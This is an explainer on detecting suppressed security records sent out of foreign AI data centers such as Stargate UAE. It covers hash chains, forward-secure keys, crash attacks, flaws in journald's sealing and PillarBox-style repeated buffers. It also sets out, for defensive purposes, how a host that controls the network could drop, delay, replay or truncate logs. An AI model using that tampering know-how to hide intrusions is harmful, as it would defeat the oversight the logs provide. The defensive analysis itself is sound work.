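# Streaming security records out of a foreign AI data center, and detecting gaps when the host controls the network

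## Model weights hosted abroad and the records sent out about them

Off-site streaming of security records means copying each entry in a facility's log, as events happen, to a server that the facility's operator does not control. Companies routinely do this with their own machines so that an intruder who takes over a server cannot also erase the evidence of the break-in. This is harder when the party being monitored runs the network that carries the log. AI developers and governments face that problem when they put valuable models or export-controlled chips in a data center abroad.

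Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards or knowledge. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, written by researchers who toured an Emirati data center in late 2024, points out that people can use AI chips remotely, so someone could divert their computing power while the hardware stays in its rack. A camera pointed at the racks would not detect the copying or the diversion.

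The host is the company or state that runs the data center and its network. Inside the data center, a device or program called the recorder watches for events and signs a record of each one, such as a door opening, an administrator login, or an attestation (a signed statement by a chip or server about its identity and the software it runs). The records go to the collector, a server that the developer or a government runs somewhere the host cannot reach. If the cryptography is sound, the host cannot forge these records, but it can still delay or drop them, and someone at the collector then has to decide why they are late or missing.

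### What is public about the Gulf

Abu Dhabi is the most prominent current case. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that forms the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and its first 200 megawatts should come online in 2026. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in the project. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Serving such models from Abu Dhabi would normally mean loading their weights there.

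Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project. A developer therefore can't treat the company and the state as independent parties that might check each other. The state-owned telecommunications company e& is not much more independent. CSIS reports that it owns 40% of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, and that G42 owns the other 60%. CSIS also relays reporting by *Wired* on years of covert hacking by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter. None of this shows that G42 would tamper with a customer's logs, but a developer should plan for a host with the skill and access to do so.

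In November 2025 the US government approved chip sales to G42 and to the Saudi company Humain, up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. It says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control arm, will monitor compliance. Two months later the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, was still urging the department to publish the requirements.

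G42 responded to those requirements with its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of rules and controls for the facilities that hold US chips. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) that the RTE involves regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments. G42 lists physical and logical access controls, personnel screening, segregation, and "continuous monitoring and logging", all aligned with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department described the RTE as already operational.

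G42's list comes from its announcement of a more ambitious plan, a Common Operating Picture that would give continuous, verifiable visibility into where the US chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 also plans to track use cryptographically at the level of tokens, presumably the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. It is unclear how far the work has progressed. In the announcement, which The National (2026) dates to late February 2026, G42 said it intended to develop the framework. In April the State Department said that G42 and its US partners were exploring it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a web page that postdates July 2026, describes G42 as piloting it with real-time visibility for US partners, and quotes Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, calling it voluntary.

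Real-time visibility from the United States implies a stream of logs out of the building, but none of these documents describes one. They omit the details that matter for catching a dishonest host: where the logs go and how quickly, who holds the signing keys, who runs the network path, and what happens when an expected record doesn't arrive.

The legal basis has also changed. Since July 10, 2026, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can receive advanced AI chips without a license, under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Their authorization lapses on April 6, 2027 unless by then they "become U.S. companies" or get a new approval. OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and five other American companies got the same access with no expiry date. Neither the rule nor the press release that announced it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department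 of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), mentions logging or monitoring inside data centers, or explains whether the conditions of November 2025 still apply to chips that no longer need a license. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in return. Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), expects the compliance frameworks that Emirati companies built for earlier approvals to shape what US officials ask for, so the RTE may last longer than the licenses that prompted it.

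Another rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it deletes the export classification for AI model weights. That probably leaves the developer's contract with the host as the main place to demand records about weights. The rule also adds a license requirement for chips when an exporter knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The July rule had already said that approved Emirati buyers remain subject to end-use controls of this type. These controls make it legally important who logs in to the chips in Abu Dhabi, and a good access log is evidence of that.

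### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a commercial monitoring service for data centers that use the company's chips, already does part of this job. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. It collects readings such as power draw, temperature, utilization and hardware errors, and streams them to NVIDIA's cloud service, where the customer can view them on a dashboard and set alerts. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

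For attestation, the agent requests measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. The signed evidence goes to a separate NVIDIA service, which compares it with reference values recorded when NVIDIA built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand. They cover Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, while the older Hopper chips get telemetry only.

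NVIDIA designed the product to help operators keep their own machines healthy, so it has clear limits as a defense against a host. It is opt-in, and in a Gulf data center the party that opts in, or later uninstalls the agent, may well be the host. The agent is read-only, and NVIDIA stressed in its first announcement of the service that its chips contain no kill switches, so a failed check only produces a warning. NVIDIA mentions signatures only for the attestation evidence. The ordinary telemetry comes from software on the operator's own server, where anyone with full administrator rights could presumably alter it before it leaves. A daily check also provides little evidence about the hours in between. Because the agent monitors only machines, some other system would have to record door openings and administrator logins, which a developer worried about stolen weights would want most.

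### Following one record out of the building

Suppose an administrator logs in at 2 a.m. to a server that holds model weights. The recorder saves the account, machine and time, and gives the entry the next sequence number.

The recorder then computes a hash of the entry, which is a short fingerprint of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single character of the entry changes the hash unpredictably, and with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two entries with the same hash. The recorder digitally signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps. The collector has the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.

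A message authentication code, a tag that both ends compute from the message and a shared secret key, takes less computation than a signature and protects the record just as well in transit. But the collector also holds the key and could forge a record, so a host accused of hiding a break-in could claim that the collector had done so. Signatures are therefore better for records that may end up in a dispute between a developer and a foreign state.

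Someone could take a valid attestation that a chip signed last week, when it was in good order, and present it again today. To prevent this, the collector first sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip must include that number in what it signs. An old attestation contains the wrong number and fails the check.

The signed record now goes to the collector, usually over TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. The two ends verify identity with certificates, agree on temporary keys, and encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. The encrypted record passes through the host's switches, routers and firewall, a national carrier's lines to the border, and an international link to the collector, which decrypts it, checks the signature and stores it. TLS protects the record only in transit, but the signature stays with it, so an auditor can still check the record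 years later.

Until a record leaves the country, all the equipment that carries it may belong to the host or to a company that answers to the same government.

### What control of the network allows

A host in that position has several options:

- It can block the stream outright, at its own firewall or at the border. From the collector's side this looks the same as a cut cable or a destroyed building, and in the Gulf that is no far-fetched excuse: Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and, as The Straits Times noted, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still suffering disruption in September.
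- It can delay records. An alarm about a login at two in the morning is worth much less at noon if the thief needed only six hours to copy the weights.
- It can reorder them, so that a door seems to open after the login that it made possible, at least to a collector that goes by time of arrival.
- It can replay old ones. Yesterday's "all doors closed" still carries a valid signature today.
- It can drop records selectively, letting the routine ones through and losing the one that matters. Encryption hides what a record says, but the host still sees its size, its timing and its destination, and may be able to guess.

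Within a single connection, TLS numbers and authenticates each piece of data, so the connection fails if a piece is replayed, reordered or missing. The host can still break the connection at any time, and TLS does not provide this protection across separate connections or for records stored inside the building.

As long as the algorithms remain unbroken and the keys stay secret, the host cannot read the records in transit, change them without detection or write new ones that pass the check. A common mistake is to let the recorder trust a certificate from any recognized authority. A state with influence over one such authority could then pose as the collector, read everything and confirm delivery of records that never left the country. Having the recorder accept only the collector's own key prevents this.

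### If the recorder lies

All of this assumes that the recorder detects the events it should, records them accurately and keeps its private key secret. That is a lot to assume, because the recorder sits in the host's building, where the host has physical access to it for years. The host might extract the key or replace the recorder's software. It might also leave the recorder untouched and keep events from reaching it, by putting a magnet on a door sensor or logging in through a machine that isn't connected to the recorder. The collector would then receive a false stream of records that arrives on time, with no gaps and with valid signatures, so no method of looking for missing records would detect the deception.

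Keys that never leave a chip, like those behind NVIDIA's attestations, make the first kind of cheating much harder, but they don't help with a door sensor. Who owns the recorder matters at least as much. G42's description of the RTE suggests that G42 does the monitoring and logging itself. If so, trusting the recorder means trusting the host, and a developer would want its own device in the building, or one that both sides have inspected, before relying heavily on the stream.

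Streaming still helps if the host later takes over the recorder, because the host cannot delete records that the collector has already received. While the recorder is uncompromised, the host can hide an event that the recorder has logged only by stopping the record from reaching the collector, and this works only if the collector cannot detect that a record is missing.

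## Counters, hash chains and seals that expose a missing record

Signing each record separately does not expose a deletion, because each signature covers only one record. Suppose the recorder signs a door opening, an administrator's login and an attestation, and the host drops the login. The collector receives two records with valid signatures and has no reason to expect a third. To expose the deletion, the recorder has to add something that links the records.

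### Sequence counters

The simplest addition is a sequence counter, a number that rises by one with each record. The recorder includes this number in the data it signs. If the collector holds records 1041, 1042 and 1045, then 1043 and 1044 are missing, and the host can't hide the gap by renumbering 1045, because that would break the signature. The collector can also use the numbers to put shuffled records back in order and to discard replayed ones, whose numbers it already has.

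Journald, the log service in many modern Linux distributions, already numbers every entry, starting at 1, according to systemd's *Journal File Format*. It also gives each series of numbers a random identifier, so that software can distinguish entry 500 of one series from entry 500 of another. If a recorder goes back to 1 whenever it loses power, the host can cut the power just after an incriminating record, and the old series ends without a visible gap. The recorder should therefore keep its counter in memory that survives a power cut.

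### Hash chains

Suppose the host delivers records 1043 and 1044 a day late and blames a faulty router. If it has stolen the signing key in the meantime, they could be harmless replacements with valid signatures. A hash chain rules this out. For each record, the recorder computes

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || record_i)`

where H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The recorder signs h_i and sends it along with the record.

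The value h_1045 depends on record 1045 and on h_1044, which depends on record 1044 and h_1043, and so on back to the first record. The collector already has h_1042, so it can start there, add the two late records, and check whether the result matches the h_1045 it received the day before. Replacing either record would produce a different value. The stolen key doesn't help the host, because the collector already has h_1045.

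A hash chain without a counter would still reveal a break between records 1042 and 1045, but the collector couldn't tell how many records were missing.

### Keys that the recorder erases

The chain is weaker for records that are still in the building. Suppose the host takes over the recorder after record 1046, while the collector's copy ends at 1042. With the signing key, the host could rewrite records 1043 to 1046 and continue the chain from there. Forward security prevents this by giving every record its own key. After using key k_i, the recorder computes

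`k_{i+1} = H(k_i)`

and erases k_i. Anyone with an early key can compute the later ones, but nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards. The collector keeps k_0 in a safe place and can compute the whole series from it. The host finds only k_1047 in the recorder, so it can't produce a valid record 1043.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes an early design that combines hash chains with evolving keys. The recorder authenticates each chain value with the current key and immediately replaces that key. It also derives an encryption key for each record from the same secret, so an intruder can't read the old records either. When the recorder starts a log, it sends the first key to the collector, which prevents the host from later deleting the entire log and claiming that none existed. The design assumes that the recorder can erase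 a key beyond recovery. An intruder who arrives after the recorder writes a record but before it erases the key can still alter that record.

The collector can compute every key, so it could also forge records, as with any shared secret key. To prevent this, the recorder can also put an ordinary signature on each chain value, using a signing key that the collector doesn't have. A host that takes over the recorder would still lack the old keys it needs to forge earlier records.

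Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect records written after an attacker takes over the recorder, because the attacker then controls what it writes. They also acknowledge that cryptography can't prevent records from being deleted. It can only reveal the deletion afterwards, if the recorder eventually gets through to the collector.

Schneier and Kelsey add that a fast, reliable and permanent channel to the collector would remove the problem, since the recorder could send each record as it was written. A developer with servers in Abu Dhabi has such a channel on most days, but the host controls when it works. For recorders without one, they suggest sending records about as often as one expects a break-in. If the likely attacker owns the building, that means sending each record immediately.

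### Tail truncation

If the stream ends at record 1042, the collector cannot tell from the records it has received whether nothing more happened or someone suppressed the record of a break-in. Removing records from the end of a stream is called tail truncation. Counters and hash chains don't expose it because they reveal a missing record only when a later one arrives.

Counters, hash chains and seals do make it hard for the host to resume the stream after cutting it off. If the host lets record 1045 through, the gap shows. If it takes over the recorder to forge record 1043, it needs a key that the recorder has already erased. The host must therefore keep the recorder silent from then on or accept a visible gap. In a busy facility, silence will soon look odd. In a quiet one, it can be made noticeable with heartbeats, which are signed messages the recorder sends on a fixed schedule even when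 it has nothing to report.

Schneier and Kelsey's design includes two features that also help:

- When someone shuts the recorder down properly, it writes a closing record and erases its last key. Nobody can then shorten the log and fake an earlier ending. A collector that knows this can treat silence after a closing record as planned and any other silence as a problem.
- Several recorders can exchange their current chain values and write them into each other's logs. If the door recorder's value for record 1044 turns up in the server recorder's stream, the collector learns that door record 1044 exists even though it never arrived. To hide a door record, the host would have to silence both streams.

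An attacker can also cut the end off a log still in the recorder's storage. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) explains that evolving keys alone don't reveal this, because every remaining entry still passes its check. The usual remedy is a single running tag. For each new entry, the recorder computes a tag from the entry, the current key and the previous tag, then deletes the previous tag. To pass off a shortened log as complete, the attacker would need an old tag that no longer exists. This protects records that pile up in the building while the link is down, but it doesn't address a cut link, because the collector legitimately holds an old tag.

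### The crash attack

Running tags may not expose a deletion if the machine then crashes. A computer holds recent data in a cache, a temporary memory, before writing it to disk, so a crash erases the newest records and may leave some older ones, along with the current key or tag, half written. Whoever checks the log afterwards has to accept this kind of damage. An attacker can therefore delete the records of a break-in and then crash the machine so that the deletion looks like ordinary crash damage. This attack became known in 2017, when every secure logging system was vulnerable to it.

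The number of unreliable records that the verifier has to tolerate depends on the size of the cache. If the cache can hold c records and the last readable record is number n, Avizheh and colleagues treat records n − c + 1 to n + c as unreliable, and call them the expendable set. With a cache of 100 records and a log that ends at 1042, that covers 943 to 1142. An intruder who breaks in, does the damage and crashes the machine within that span leaves no usable evidence.

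SLiC, a system proposed by the researchers who discovered the attack, encrypts every entry and stores the entries in a scrambled order, so an intruder doesn't know which ones to remove. But someone who can look at the file after each new entry, as an insider can, learns where the entries go by comparing versions, and can restore the log to an earlier state. Searching for a keyword is also slow, because it requires unscrambling the whole file.

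Avizheh and colleagues' scheme keeps the log readable and holds two keys in a small protected memory. One key changes with every record, and the other changes at random intervals. An attacker who wants to roll the log back past the slower key's last change needs a value that the recorder has already erased, and the random timing makes it hard to know how far back is safe. This reduces the attacker's chance of success but doesn't eliminate it. The scheme ran significantly faster than SLiC on a desktop computer and a Raspberry Pi.

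Another remedy is to make crashes less destructive. In *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs*, Blass and Noubir (2019), who discovered the attack, mix each record into several cells of a table, using the evolving key to choose the cells. If a crash or an attacker destroys some cells, the verifier can rebuild the lost records from the rest. With five cells per record, the table is only 12% larger than a plain log. It can tolerate losing up to about the square root of the total number of records, or 1,000 in a log of a million.

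The attack suits a host because it controls the building's electricity and can easily explain a power cut. With streaming, only records still in the recorder are at risk, so the recorder should send each one immediately and keep a copy on disk until it gets a receipt, which is the collector's signed confirmation of the records it holds.

### Trees for checking a long log

Checking one record in the middle of a hash chain is slow. To prove that a login is in the log, someone has to supply every link between it and a chain value that the collector trusts. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, puts the size of that proof at 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 KB for the alternative it proposes.

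In a Merkle tree, the hash of each record is a leaf. Each pair of neighboring hashes is hashed together to form the level above, until a single root remains that depends on every record. To prove that a record is in the log, the recorder supplies the record and one neighboring hash from each level. The collector uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the signed root. Doubling the number of records adds only one level, so a log of 80 million records needs about 27 levels.

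The same structure can show that nobody has altered earlier records. Suppose the collector has Monday's root and receives another on Friday. The recorder sends a small set of hashes from which the collector can recompute both roots. If both match, Friday's log contains all of Monday's records, unchanged and in the same positions. The recorder can also delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

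Crosby and Wallach assume that the party keeping the log is dishonest from the start. That assumption fits a host that runs its own logging system, as G42 seems to do, better than a trusted recorder. Such a host could show one version of the log to the developer and another to the US government, so the developer and the government must compare the roots they receive. Someone must also keep asking for proofs, because the host can tamper freely with a new record if it knows nobody will check it. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

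A collector that receives the whole stream rarely needs a hash tree. A tree is useful when an outside auditor wants to check one login among millions, or when only a slow backup link is working. Like a hash chain, it does not reveal tail truncation, because a record that the host never added does not affect the root.

### Keeping up with a busy server

Doors and administrator logins produce so few records that almost any of these schemes can handle them. A detailed log of server activity is much harder to handle, because a modern operating system can process hundreds of thousands of system calls per second. These are requests from programs to open a file, start a process or send data, and copying model weights would leave traces among them.

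*CUSTOS*, a 2020 paper by Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, describes a system that secures logs with an enclave, a protected area of the processor whose memory even the operating system can't read. As each event occurs, the enclave adds it to a running hash, which takes little computation. Signing the hash takes much more, so the enclave does it only when an auditor asks. Custos secured up to 1,086,956 events per second, against at most 1,266 for an earlier enclave-based system on the same hardware. It slowed demanding workloads by 2% to 7% compared with unprotected logging. In a network of 100 machines that audited one another at random, the checks added 3% to network traffic.

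Audits on request also help detect tail truncation. If the host blocks the auditor's request or the reply, the auditor knows that an answer is missing.

The design depends on the enclave keeping its key secret. Paccagnella and colleagues designed it against an intruder with full control of the operating system, not a host with physical access to the machine. Restarts are again a weak point, because an enclave saves its state to ordinary storage before it shuts down, and the host can restore an older copy, which rolls back the log. Hardware counters that only go up can expose this, but they wear out after about a million uses. The earlier system raised its counter once every 50 events, which at Custos's top speed would wear out a counter in under a minute.

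Logging software also drops entries when it is overloaded, even with no attacker involved. An entry dropped before it is numbered leaves no gap, but one dropped afterward leaves a gap in the sequence the collector receives, which looks like suppression. A host could cause the overload deliberately by flooding the server with pointless activity.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured how bad this gets and built a system called Nitro to reduce it. Earlier designs mostly added cryptography to an existing logger, while Nitro's authors designed the two together. Nitro runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, through a standard feature called eBPF that doesn't require rebuilding the kernel. It works as follows:

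1. When a system call occurs, Nitro encodes it compactly. In a test that simulates a mail server, the average entry took 24 bytes, against 850 for Linux's standard audit tool.
2. It computes an authentication code for the entry with a fresh key, combines the code with a running tag, and replaces the key. It does this before the entry goes anywhere else, because an intruder who gains full control a moment later could otherwise alter entries in the queue.
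3. Each processor core does this separately with its own key and tag, so the cores don't wait for one another. On a 36-core machine the secrets take up about 1.2 KB. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, kept 3.2 MB of keys in memory, which gave an attacker much more to steal.
4. The entries wait in two layers of memory. Nitro empties one every 200 milliseconds and the other every second, so it writes to disk less often.
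5. Now and then Nitro encrypts the current tag and stores it with the log. An auditor can use these stored tags to find roughly where tampering began. KennyLoggings stored its tags unencrypted, so an attacker could delete the latest entries and put back the matching old tag.

Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on realistic workloads. The share of log data lost in four of the seven stress tests was:

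| System | Mail server | File search | Reading and writing files | Compiling the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 (earlier tamper-evident logger) | 93.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 30.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | 35.7% | 48.9% | 52.1% | 9.8% |
| eAudit (no tamper protection) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Under heavy load, QuickLog2 lost nearly all the records it was supposed to protect. The second row supports designing the logger and the cryptography together, since Nitro's cryptography did far worse when Zhao and colleagues attached it to someone else's logger. But even Nitro's 2% loss would be a problem for a collector that treats every gap as suspicious, because a host could hide a few deletions among the accidental losses. These loads were extreme, and a sensible design would keep the door and login records in a separate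 stream that never carries that much traffic.

A variant, Nitro-R, discards repeated entries before signing, so it loses less. Zhao and colleagues still recommend plain Nitro for government facilities and critical infrastructure, where a complete log matters more. Both versions only provide evidence after the fact, and an attacker with full control can still wipe the disk.

### The flaws in journald's seals

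Journald has an optional feature called Forward Secure Sealing. It divides time into periods, typically 15 minutes long, and seals each period's entries with a key that it then replaces. An auditor can compute the key for any period directly. Dörre and Ottenhues (2023), in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, found no flaw in the cryptography but found three ways to defeat the seals.

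The worst one let an intruder change old entries without detection. The program that verifies a log checked that old keys hadn't sealed new entries, but not that new keys hadn't sealed old ones. An intruder could take the current key from the machine, change last month's entries and reseal them with that key, and the log would still pass. Erasing old keys is meant to prevent this. Dörre and Ottenhues supplied a simple fix, which is to also check that each entry's time falls within the period of its key.

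Another flaw allowed a form of tail truncation. Journald didn't write a seal for a period with no entries, so an intruder could delete the last few sealed periods and the log would look as if nothing had happened in them. Sealing every period, including empty ones, fixes this. The last flaw was in the index that journald uses for searches. The seals didn't cover the index and the checking program didn't test it fully, so an intruder could make some searches skip entries that were still in the log.

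According to a report in MITRE's *CVE 2023 31438*, the public vulnerability entry for the truncation flaw, the developers of systemd, the software suite that includes journald, denied that any of the findings was a vulnerability. As of September 2026, Debian's *CVE-2023-31439* still listed the rewriting flaw as unfixed, even in systemd version 262, and rated it "unimportant". The truncation flaw may have been addressed, since docs.rs' *sdjournal 0.1.15*, the code of an independent program for reading journald's files, supports a "sealed continuous" mode in which a skipped period counts as corruption.

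Few people seem to use Forward-Secure Sealing, which may explain the lack of urgency. A systemd developer removed it from a Linux package after a call for users drew one reply, from someone who had tried it once (Jędrzejewski-Szmek, 2022, *Drop forward-secure-sealing code from sd-journal and tools*). A year later, the same developer proposed phasing it out of systemd entirely, in a message quoted in Obenour's *deprecating Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS) in the journal* (2023).

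The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, uses journald's sealing in Ghaf, its secure computing platform. Ghaf seals its logs every 15 minutes by default, with a storage overhead of about 0.5%. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* lists backdated entries among the things the seals prevent, but journald's missing check makes backdating possible.

The same page describes other weaknesses. After each restart, a short time passes before sealing begins. Ghaf also keeps a list of damaged log files that its checker should excuse, such as those left by a sudden power cut. An intruder with full control can add a doctored file to that list and turn a failed check into a pass. Ghaf therefore advises checking the logs on a separate machine, with a copy of the key kept elsewhere. No seal can prevent the deletion of an entire log, so Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit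 Logs* recommends forwarding the records to a remote server.

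## Selective dropping of encrypted traffic and defences against it

The host can't read the records on their way to a remote server, but their size, timing and destination may be enough for it to recognize an alarm and hold it back.

### What size and timing give away

Rescorla acknowledges in *RFC 9846*, the current standard for TLS 1.3, that the protocol doesn't hide the length of the data it carries. An observer can learn a lot from length and timing, especially when only a few different messages are possible. Security records are close to this worst case. A door sensor, for example, may send only two different messages, and every "door closed" message is about the same length.

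Smart-home devices have the same problem, because each type of event produces packets of about the same size every time. In a one-minute traffic sample from *Network Traffic Shaping for Enhancing Privacy in IoT Systems* (2021), a 270-byte packet marks when a camera detected motion, and a 1,117-byte packet marks when the user of a sleep monitor fell asleep.

Timing would matter more in a data center. On a quiet night the recorder might send one attestation result an hour. A break-in could produce a door record, a login and a string of file accesses within a minute, and the host would see the burst of traffic. The host can also learn what traffic an event produces by opening its own doors and watching what leaves the building.

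In *Blinded and Confused*, O'Connor, Enck and Reaves (2019) found telemetry flaws in 22 of 24 smart-home devices that let an attacker silently suppress alerts or confuse the system about a device's state. According to Help Net Security's *Flaws in the design of IoT devices prevent them from notifying homeowners*, many of the devices sent heartbeats that were easy to tell apart from alerts. Malware on the home network could pass the heartbeats and block the alerts, and the homeowner's app would keep showing that all was well.

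O'Connor suggested making heartbeats and alerts indistinguishable, which requires padding them with meaningless data so that they look alike. In a press release from NC State, he also suggested putting a count of recent alerts in each heartbeat, so that the system would detect if three had gone out and none had arrived. A recorder that numbers its records already has this protection.

The collector's replies can also reveal an alarm. Rescorla warns that an attacker may release messages a few at a time and watch which ones get a response. If the collector acknowledges alarms at once but routine records in batches, the host can identify alarms by their quicker replies. The replies therefore need a fixed size and schedule too.

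### One record, one connection or the whole link

How easily the host can drop a single record depends on how the records are sent. Some logging systems send each one in a separate packet with no confirmation of receipt, so the host only has to discard the right packet. The sequence counter reveals the loss as soon as a later record arrives.

The host can't remove a single record from within a TLS connection, but a record can still be lost when the connection breaks. Logging software often treats a record as delivered once it has passed the record to the operating system, and after reconnecting it sends the next one. A recorder avoids this loss if it waits for the receiver's receipt before treating a record as delivered.

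Cutting the whole connection is cruder than selective dropping because it stops the routine records along with the alarm. The collector can therefore notice quickly, if it was expecting to receive something during that time.

Slowing the link is probably the easiest kind of interference to excuse, since ordinary networks also get congested. Every record eventually arrives, with a valid signature and no missing sequence numbers, so counters and hash chains detect nothing wrong. To detect the delay, the collector has to compare each record's timestamp with its arrival time. If the host halves the speed of a link that was just fast enough, the collector will be half an hour behind after an hour. The backlog builds up in the recorder, which may run out of space and start discarding records without any further interference by the host.

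### PillarBox

*PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for relaying security alerts from a machine that an attacker may be about to take over. The paper assumes that the attacker controls the network and can therefore see the size and timing of messages and block any of them. The attacker then takes over the machine sending the alerts. If the break-in triggers an alert, the attacker tries to destroy it before it leaves the machine or block it on the way.

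An ordinary logger sends each alert once, so the attacker needs to stop only one message. PillarBox sends the same alert again and again:

1. The machine keeps a buffer with a fixed number of slots, all of the same size. It encrypts each new record and puts it into the buffer immediately. Forward security protects the records already there if an intruder takes over later.
2. When the buffer is full, each new record overwrites the oldest one. Records leave the buffer only in this way. The machine doesn't remove them after sending them.
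3. On a regular schedule, the machine encrypts the entire buffer again and sends all of it. The extra layer of encryption makes two transmissions look unrelated even if they contain almost the same records.
4. The receiver checks that the buffer is intact and compares its record numbers with those it already has. Suppose that it has everything up to record 6,000. A buffer with records 5,011 to 6,010 overlaps with that, so nothing is missing. A buffer that starts at 6,101 means that 100 records have expired without arriving.

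The attacker can't selectively remove an alert from the buffer, because any change makes the check fail. The attacker also can't easily tell whether the buffer contains an alert, because the encrypted data is the same size whether or not the break-in triggered one. Blocking all further transmissions would hide any alert, but would raise suspicion if there was none. Bowers and colleagues use the term "stealth" for hiding whether an alert exists. This feature is optional, and it can extend to the activity of the alerting software and potentially to the rules that decide what triggers an alert.

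Stealth probably works less well against a host that can watch the recorder continuously. An insider like the one Avizheh and colleagues consider might notice when a slot changes. The recorder can reduce this problem by writing one entry every second, using a dummy entry when nothing has happened.

Bowers and colleagues tested PillarBox on alerts that a machine sent about its own takeover, and it protected those alerts from suppression, tampering and discovery. They conclude from measurements on the machine and log data from a large enterprise that the overhead is minimal. The bandwidth PillarBox uses depends on its settings.

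### What repetition costs the host and the developer

For example, a recorder might keep a buffer of 1,000 records of 1 KB each, adding one record a second and sending the whole buffer every 10 seconds. Each transmission is 1 MB, or 8 megabits, so the stream needs 0.8 Mbit/s. Each record stays in the buffer for 1,000 seconds and is sent about 100 times, so the host has to block every transmission for about 17 minutes to suppress it.

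In general, with N records of size s in the buffer, r new records per second and T seconds between transmissions:

`bandwidth = N × s / T`

`copies of each record = N / (r × T)`

`time the host must block everything = N / r`

The last formula doesn't contain T. Sending the buffer less often saves bandwidth without shortening the blackout that the host needs, although each record then gets fewer chances to slip through. With one new 1 KB record a second, some possible settings are:

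| Records in buffer | Sent every | Bandwidth | Copies of each record | Blackout needed to lose one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 0.8 Mbit/s | 100 | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 60 seconds | 0.13 Mbit/s | 17 | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 60 seconds | 1.3 Mbit/s | 167 | 2.8 hours |
| 86,400 | 60 seconds | 11.5 Mbit/s | 1,440 | 24 hours |

The option in the last row seems affordable for a data center that costs billions of dollars. With it, the host would have to cut the link for a full day before a single record was lost.

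Repetition also makes it hard to blame a missing record on an unreliable line. If each transmission in the first row had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of all 100 failing would be less than one in 10^30. Real failures come in long stretches, so a 17-minute outage can happen by accident. But the collector then loses contact completely, so the host can't claim that a single packet was lost by chance.

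A host that only wants to delay records can still do so fairly easily. If it blocks the link for 16 minutes and then restores it, every record arrives and no sequence number is missing. That delay is enough for a thief who needs 16 minutes, and a larger buffer doesn't help. The collector has to react when records stop arriving.

The host could also flood the buffer. At 100 new records a second, the buffer in the example is completely overwritten in 10 seconds, and a series of failed logins might push out the record of a successful one. The collector would detect the gap, but the missing records would be lost unless the recorder also had them on disk. A separate buffer for door and login records prevents this.

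If the buffer exists only in memory, cutting the recorder's power a few seconds after the login would also destroy the record before its first transmission. This is a version of the crash attack. One of the usual remedies is to send each new record at once, but here the extra transmission would reveal that something had happened. A shorter interval between transmissions avoids this but uses more bandwidth.

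### Constant-rate sending

PillarBox hides alarms by sending blocks of equal size on a fixed schedule. A developer can do the same for any stream by sending it through a tunnel, which carries the real packets inside its own encrypted packets. The tunnel sends at a constant rate and adds padding when there is nothing to carry. TLS padding can produce such cover traffic, but Rescorla leaves its use to the application and warns that strong defences will probably cause delays and extra traffic.

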